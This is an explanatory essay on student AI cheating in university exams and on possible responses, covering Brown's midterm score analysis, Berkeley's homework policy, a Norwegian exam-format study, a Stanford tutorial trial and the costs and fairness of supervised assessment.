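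The 86 students who took Serrano's midterm averaged 96 out of 100. The median was 98, and about 40 students had perfect scores, according to The Brown Daily Herald (2026). Earlier midterms had averaged between 65 and 80, and Serrano had made this one harder. When his graders gave ChatGPT the questions, it proved one result with a convoluted argument, although a short, direct proof exists. Dozens of students had given the same argument.

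Serrano told the class what he had found and gave them a chance to prove him wrong with an in-person final. The midterm would count only if the two sets of grades roughly matched. Eighteen students then dropped the course and nine missed the final. Twenty-two of these 27 students had perfect midterm scores, as Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*.

The remaining 59 students averaged 48.8 on the final, in a course where that average had never been below 65. Serrano voided the midterm, made the final worth 80% of the grade and lowered the pass mark from 50 to 40. Nineteen students still failed. He concluded that at least 50 of the 86 students had used AI on the midterm.

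### What the Brown scores can show

The fall in the average has several possible innocent explanations. The final may have been harder, and students had less time and probably more anxiety. Chad Topaz and Utsav Bahl, in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, tested these explanations by looking at each student's pair of scores. If everyone lost 40 points because the final was harder, the best students on the midterm should still have come out near the top. Topaz and Bahl treat a score as the student's command of the material plus luck on the day, which gives

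expected correlation = (spread of ability)² ÷ ((spread of ability)² + (spread of luck)²).

A correlation of 1 means one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means it is no help. With plausible spreads of 12 points for ability and 7 for luck, the formula gives an expected correlation of 144 ÷ 193, or 0.75. Midterm scores were crowded near 100, which lowers the expected correlation to an average of 0.59 in simulated classes. The actual correlation was 0.06. When Topaz and Bahl randomly shuffled the final exam scores among the students 100,000 times, 65% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as far from zero.

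The statistical test would have detected a link of the expected strength between the two exams' scores more than 90% of the time, but it would usually have missed a weak one. The innocent explanations can therefore account for the lower average but not, at realistic levels of luck, for why students' ranking did not carry over from one exam to the other. Answers that students had not produced themselves would explain the change in ranking, as would a final on largely different material, though one instructor wrote both exams for the same course.

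The scores don't show whether students used AI or copied each other, and some study partners had handed in nearly identical papers with the same mistakes. ChatGPT's odd proof is better evidence of AI use. Together with the scores, it makes widespread cheating by far the most likely explanation, but Serrano's figure of 50 students is a guess. Some of the 22 students with perfect scores who left may have left because they couldn't face taking an exam in person.

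The scores can't identify individual cheats either. TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* suggests that only two students probably worked without AI, because only those two had similar scores on both exams. But an honest student could easily lose 20 points on a harder exam with less time. Brown's academic code committee asked Serrano for a separate complaint and exam paper for each student, which is reasonable before punishing anybody. Voiding the midterm for the whole class did not require such proof.

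Serrano's class may also have been unusual. It normally had about 30 students but nearly tripled in size after he announced the take-home format, so it probably attracted students who wanted that format. In a Cornell University study of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities, only 9% said they had used AI to cheat. Students under-report cheating, but the gap between 9% and Serrano's 58% is too wide to assume that his class was typical.

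### Homework without marks at Berkeley

Serrano has ended take-home exams and given weekly homework no weight in the final grade. Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, now gives credit for handing homework in on time, whether or not the answers are right. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* that Borcherds thinks marking for correctness gives students a reason to use AI and "penalizes students for honesty". Borcherds calls the new arrangement "not a very good system" but has found no better one.

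Borcherds also considers online exams a waste of time, but his evidence is less precise than Serrano's. Tom's Hardware's *Fields Medal-winning UC Berkeley professor ends graded homework due to AI cheating* quotes him as saying, without giving figures, that the average score "increases a lot" in online exams. Studies from before ChatGPT do give figures. In one that Topaz and Bahl review, scores in two online courses were 18.6 and 13.5 points lower once the instructors monitored exams by webcam. Stress at being recorded may explain part of that gap. Across 49 studies of ability tests, unsupervised test-takers scored only 0.20 standard deviations higher than supervised ones.

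Hoodline (2026), citing the student newspaper The Daily Californian, reports the share of F grades in three Berkeley computing courses in spring 2026: 35.3% in the introductory course CS 10, 16.8% in EECS 127 (optimisation) and 10.6% in CS 61A. Dan Garcia, who teaches CS 10, told The College Fix that close to 30 students had been caught cheating on take-home exams, and that students who rely on AI "just really aren't ready" at exam time.

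AI is probably only part of the explanation for these failures. Gireeja Ranade, who taught the optimisation course, said many students had struggled with linear algebra, which they were supposed to know already. One student told her that their earlier course had allowed AI in homework and exams. She and Garcia have also signed a letter asking the university to bring back standardised admissions tests, so they evidently think some students arrive underprepared.

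Completion credit does not penalize honest mistakes, but students can also earn it by copying a chatbot's answers. Their only remaining reason to do the problems themselves is the exam, which may be weeks away. An exam that far off does not seem to have motivated most of the Chinese pupils in Strömberg and colleagues' study.

### Five years of one Norwegian course

Other universities have moved towards supervision. Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to put a proctor in every exam room from July, ending 133 years of unsupervised exams under an honour code. In Denmark, Aarhus University's newspaper Omnibus reports that the Business Administration programme has largely abandoned pure take-home assignments. Carsten Bergenholtz, who teaches at Aarhus, told Omnibus that chatbots failed his course's exam when he first tried them on it. They can now earn top grades, and he advises against classic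 take-home exams.

*Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) examines how such a change affected grades in a compulsory course on organisation and leadership at UiT The Arctic University of Norway. From 2021 to 2024, students took the exam at home and could use any source. In 2025, because of generative AI, the university moved it to a supervised room without books or internet access. The main examiner, the grading criteria and the type of question stayed the same. Over the five years, 1,066 students took the course.

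Between about 3% and 6% of students failed in each take-home year, compared with 18.4% in 2025. There were also fewer Bs and Cs and slightly more Es, while the share of As barely changed. The overall change in grades is far too large to be due to chance, and failing grades account for about 81% of the statistic that measures it. The researchers suggest that some students near the pass mark had come to depend on AI.

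They are careful about the cause, though, because they had no data on who used AI. The new format also took away books and notes, set a tighter time limit and added the pressure of an exam hall, all of which would hurt weak students most. The examiners had discussed the risk of marking the 2025 scripts down for less polished prose, but may not have avoided it entirely.

The results from before ChatGPT are another reason for caution about attributing the gap to AI. Almost nobody failed the take-home exam in 2021 either, when students had no capable chatbot to write it for them. The failure rate then rose slightly until 2023 and fell in 2024. If AI had been keeping many weak students from failing, the rate should have fallen more clearly after 2022, unless students were also learning less. A supervised exam from 2021 would help separate the effects of AI and the exam room, but the course didn't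 have one. The result is good evidence that the two formats no longer certify the same thing, and perhaps never did, but weak evidence of how much of the gap is due to AI.

### How a Stanford tutorial works

Supervised exams measure what students know at the end of a course, but they don't make students practise during it. John Duchi, Will Hartog and Dennis Sun tried to solve that problem in an introductory probability course at Stanford University in spring 2026. Their 2026 paper, *What's Old Is New*, describes a randomised trial of weekly tutorials modelled on those at Oxford and Cambridge, where one tutor meets a few students to discuss their work.

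Every student in the course had to hand in six problems a week, but nobody marked the tutorial group's work. Instead, after the deadline, these students met in groups of four with a teaching assistant or the professor for 50 minutes. Each student solved one problem at the board without notes, and learned which problem it was only when their turn came. The others kept off their devices, followed the argument and could make suggestions if the presenter got stuck.

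The problems at the board were new variants of the homework. One homework problem asked for the probability of a flush in Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which a player makes a hand from seven cards. A flush needs at least five cards of the same suit. With C(n, k) as the number of ways to choose k cards from n, the answer is

4 × [C(13,5) × C(39,2) + C(13,6) × C(39,1) + C(13,7)] ÷ C(52,7) ≈ 3.1%.

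The first term counts hands with exactly five cards of a given suit, the next two count hands with six and seven, and the 4 covers the four suits. The tutorial variant was about Bridge, where two partners hold 26 cards between them. It asked for the probability that they have at least ten cards in one suit. A student who understood the first problem can set up the second in the same way:

4 × [C(13,10) × C(39,16) + C(13,11) × C(39,15) + C(13,12) × C(39,14) + C(39,13)] ÷ C(52,26) ≈ 10.4%.

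Memorising the poker solution is little help with the Bridge problem, because every number is different. Adding up the four suits also doesn't give the exact answer, as it does in poker. Seven cards can't contain two flushes, but 26 cards can include ten in each of two suits, and the sum counts those hands twice. The error is only about 0.03 percentage points, but it gives a tutor a good follow-up question.

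Another pair of problems used a variable X that equals 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The homework problem was to find the average of log₂ X, which is 2, and the tutorial problem was to find the average of √X, which is about 2.41. A common mistake is to average X first and then take the logarithm or the root, which gives infinity both times because the average of X is infinite.

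Tutors graded each student 0, 1 or 2 for effort, preparation and helping others, and these scores replaced the homework part of the course grade. Correct answers weren't required, so a student who prepared but got stuck could earn the same 2 as one who solved the problem easily. The scale took seconds to apply and left little to argue about. Two in-class exams measured mastery.

### The results and their weaknesses

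The researchers gave students a 12-question pretest, then randomly split those with the same score between tutorials and a control group. Both groups attended the same lectures and took the same exams. The control group handed in the same homework and received marks for it. The staff advised these students not to use AI and offered them a weekly 50-minute section in which an assistant worked through problems.

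| | Tutorials | Control | Difference | Difference adjusted for pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm (66 students) | 72.7% | 58.4% | 14.3 points | 14.9 points |
| Final (64 students) | 59.5% | 50.0% | 9.5 points | 11.4 points |

The paper doesn't report effect sizes in SD, but its standard errors imply roughly 0.75 SD on both exams, measured against the spread that remains after adjusting for the pretest. That is more than twice the benchmark of 0.3 SD for human tutoring, and small trials with results this large usually overestimate the effect somewhat. The adjusted difference is plausibly between about 5 and 25 points on the midterm and between 4 and 19 on the final.

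The most serious problem is unequal contact time. Tutorials counted towards the grade, while students in the control group could skip their sections without penalty. A control student who never went to a section had about eight hours less teaching over the ten-week term. Tutorial students also saw four unfamiliar problems a week, much as they would in an exam. As in Hardt and colleagues' trial of a German tutoring programme, the effect of the teaching can't be separated from that of having a regular appointment.

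It also can't show how much of the gain came from preventing students from delegating their homework to AI. Duchi and colleagues suspect that AI lowered learning in the control group, but they didn't measure its use, and tutorials might have helped just as much in 2019, before ChatGPT. A third group with compulsory sections of the usual kind would have helped separate the effect of contact time. An instructor deciding what to do next term may care more about the whole package than its parts, but the cheaper versions that most universities could afford would keep only some of those parts.

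Of the 80 students enrolled, 66 answered the consent form and all agreed to the use of their data, so the published results leave out the other 14. If weak students in the tutorial group were more likely than others not to answer, the published gap between the groups is too large. But if seven students were missing from each group and the missing control students were average, the missing tutorial students would have to average below 10 out of 100 on the final to erase the difference. The missing students could therefore have inflated the effect but are unlikely to account for all of it. The researchers say that the full results, which they can't publish, are consistent with their conclusions.

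This was one course with one instructor at a wealthy private university. Duchi and colleagues are running a larger study across several subjects. Probability suits the format because a tutor can change the numbers or the setting of a problem and see within minutes whether a student follows the method. The equivalent for a 3,000-word history essay is less obvious.

### What tutorials for 200 students would cost

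A class of 200 split into groups of four needs 50 tutorials a week. The Stanford assistants had ten-hour weekly appointments and led four tutorials each. At that rate the class needs 12.5 assistants working 125 hours a week in total, or 1.6 students per assistant-hour. Stanford's normal ratio is 1.5 to 2.0, so it can run tutorials with roughly the staff it already has. Large public universities have about 3 to 4 students per assistant-hour, so they would need more assistants.

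| Class of 200 | Assistant-hours per week | Students per assistant-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorials, 4 per ten-hour assistant | 125 | 1.6 |
| Tutorials, 15 per twenty-hour assistant | 67 | 3.0 |
| Staff available at a ratio of 3 | 67 | 3.0 |
| Staff available at a ratio of 4 | 50 | 4.0 |

At a public university with three students per assistant-hour, the Stanford arrangement would take 58 more hours a week, or nearly six extra ten-hour assistants for a single course. With four students per assistant-hour, it would take 75 more hours. Duchi and colleagues argue that tutorials are feasible anywhere with fewer than four students per assistant-hour, but that is true only if assistants spend most of their paid time in tutorials. An assistant on a twenty-hour contract could technically hold 15 tutorials, but the researchers say this may not be desirable. The tutor's questions would probably also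 be worse by the fifteenth repetition of the Bridge problem.

Tutorials also save some time, because nobody has to mark the homework and students need office hours less. Stanford has also hired senior undergraduates who did well in the course, and they cost less than doctoral students. For a class of 200, meeting every other week, as in the German programme, would halve the number of tutorials to 25 a week, as would groups of eight. The Stanford trial tested neither change, and larger groups would leave some students without a turn at the board.

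### Luck in a single exam

A supervised exam is better evidence than a take-home exam that students did their own work, but a single exam is a noisy measure of what they know. If luck on the day has a standard deviation of 7 points, as Topaz and Bahl assume in their main model, a student whose true level is 55 has about a 24% chance of failing an exam with a pass mark of 50. Averaging four such exams would cut that chance to about 8%. Moving marks into one final, as Serrano had to do with 80% of them, gives more assurance that students did the work themselves but makes their grades depend more on luck.

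Oral exams can introduce another source of error, because students get different questions and some examiners help more than others. Phil Gressman, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, replaced his written final with individual oral exams in 2020 and has kept them. He says follow-up questions give him a better sense of what students understand. He may well be right, but his confidence isn't evidence that a colleague would have given the same marks. The Stanford tutorials largely avoid this problem by grading students on effort at the board and testing mastery in written exams.

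Some instructors hope to make oral exams affordable by having AI conduct them. *Explain Your Code* (2026) reports on a course in which 247 students submitted three programming exercises and an AI examined many of them on their own code. In 58 cases, a student was examined more than once on the same exercise. Scores rose between the first and last sitting, but the researchers don't take this as evidence that students improved. Students mostly retook exams that had gone badly, and because a bad result is partly chance, the next one would tend to be better anyway. A retake gives a student another chance at a lucky score, so retakes are fairer if everyone can have one.

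### Anxiety and disability

Anxious students do somewhat worse on tests. Among students beyond school age, the correlation between test anxiety and scores on achievement tests is −0.24, according to a research synthesis that Topaz and Bahl cite. Even if the whole link were causal, anxiety would account for about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24²). But this figure compares anxious students with calm ones in the same conditions, so it doesn't show how much a whole class's scores fall when its test moves from home to an exam hall. An average is also a poor guide to how the few students who panic will do. Serrano chose a take-home exam because some of his students could not face a classroom.

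Supervised formats also create barriers for disabled students that a take-home exam often avoids. An eleven-hour window gives students who write slowly or need breaks enough time without a special request. In a three-hour exam, the same students have to apply for extra time, a computer or a separate room. Solving a problem aloud at the board is hard for someone with a stammer or a hearing impairment, and a tutor who grades engagement may mistake the difficulty for a lack of preparation. Universities can offer alternatives, such as a one-to-one session or written answers under supervision, but each takes staff time that the calculation for 200 students does not include.

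### Online degrees and hidden devices

Students on fully online degrees may have to travel far or take a day off work to attend an exam. Their universities can rent local test centres or monitor exams by webcam. The lower scores in the two online courses suggest that webcams deter some cheating, but a webcam shows only part of the room. Universities could also hold tutorials by video. The German tutors worked by video call, but in 2021 their students had no chatbot that could answer a tutor's question while they talked. Duchi and colleagues do not know whether their tutorials would still have the same benefits online.

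In-person exams are not perfectly secure either. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) describes glasses with a built-in camera and AI that can supply answers without the instructor noticing, and ordinary-looking calculators that do the same. A ban on electronic devices, which Borcherds already has in his exams, covers the calculators, but glasses are harder to ban because many students need them to read the exam. Tutorials are less vulnerable, since students have to explain each step aloud to someone a few feet away.

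### Projects that take weeks

Some skills develop only over weeks of independent work, which a supervised exam cannot accommodate. *Hands-On Beyond Classrooms* (2026) describes a control engineering course that gave students laboratory kits to take home for their semester projects. The failure rate fell from 21% among 281 earlier students to 3.4% among the 57 who had the kits, although the exam content and the teachers had not changed. Midterm scores rose only slightly, from a median of 14 to 15 points, and about half of the earlier failures were students who gave up during the term. The kits may therefore have done more to keep students in the course than to increase how much each one learned.

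The later group is small, with a failure rate that corresponds to two students, and it may have differed from the earlier years in other ways. The result is still a reason to keep unsupervised work even if take-home grades are dropped, because students can do a project at home and then show in an exam what they learned from it. Ansari's review of research and policies similarly supports testing unaided ability as one part of a degree programme, but not a general return to supervised exams. Of the 55 policy documents, 21 mention checking work orally or through a record of how the student did it.

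Emily Hammer, also at the University of Pennsylvania, pairs the written papers in her seminars with oral exams. Students can still have a chatbot draft the paper, but they then have to defend an argument they didn't develop. At 15 minutes per student, oral exams for a class of 60 would take 15 hours, on top of the time spent reading the papers.
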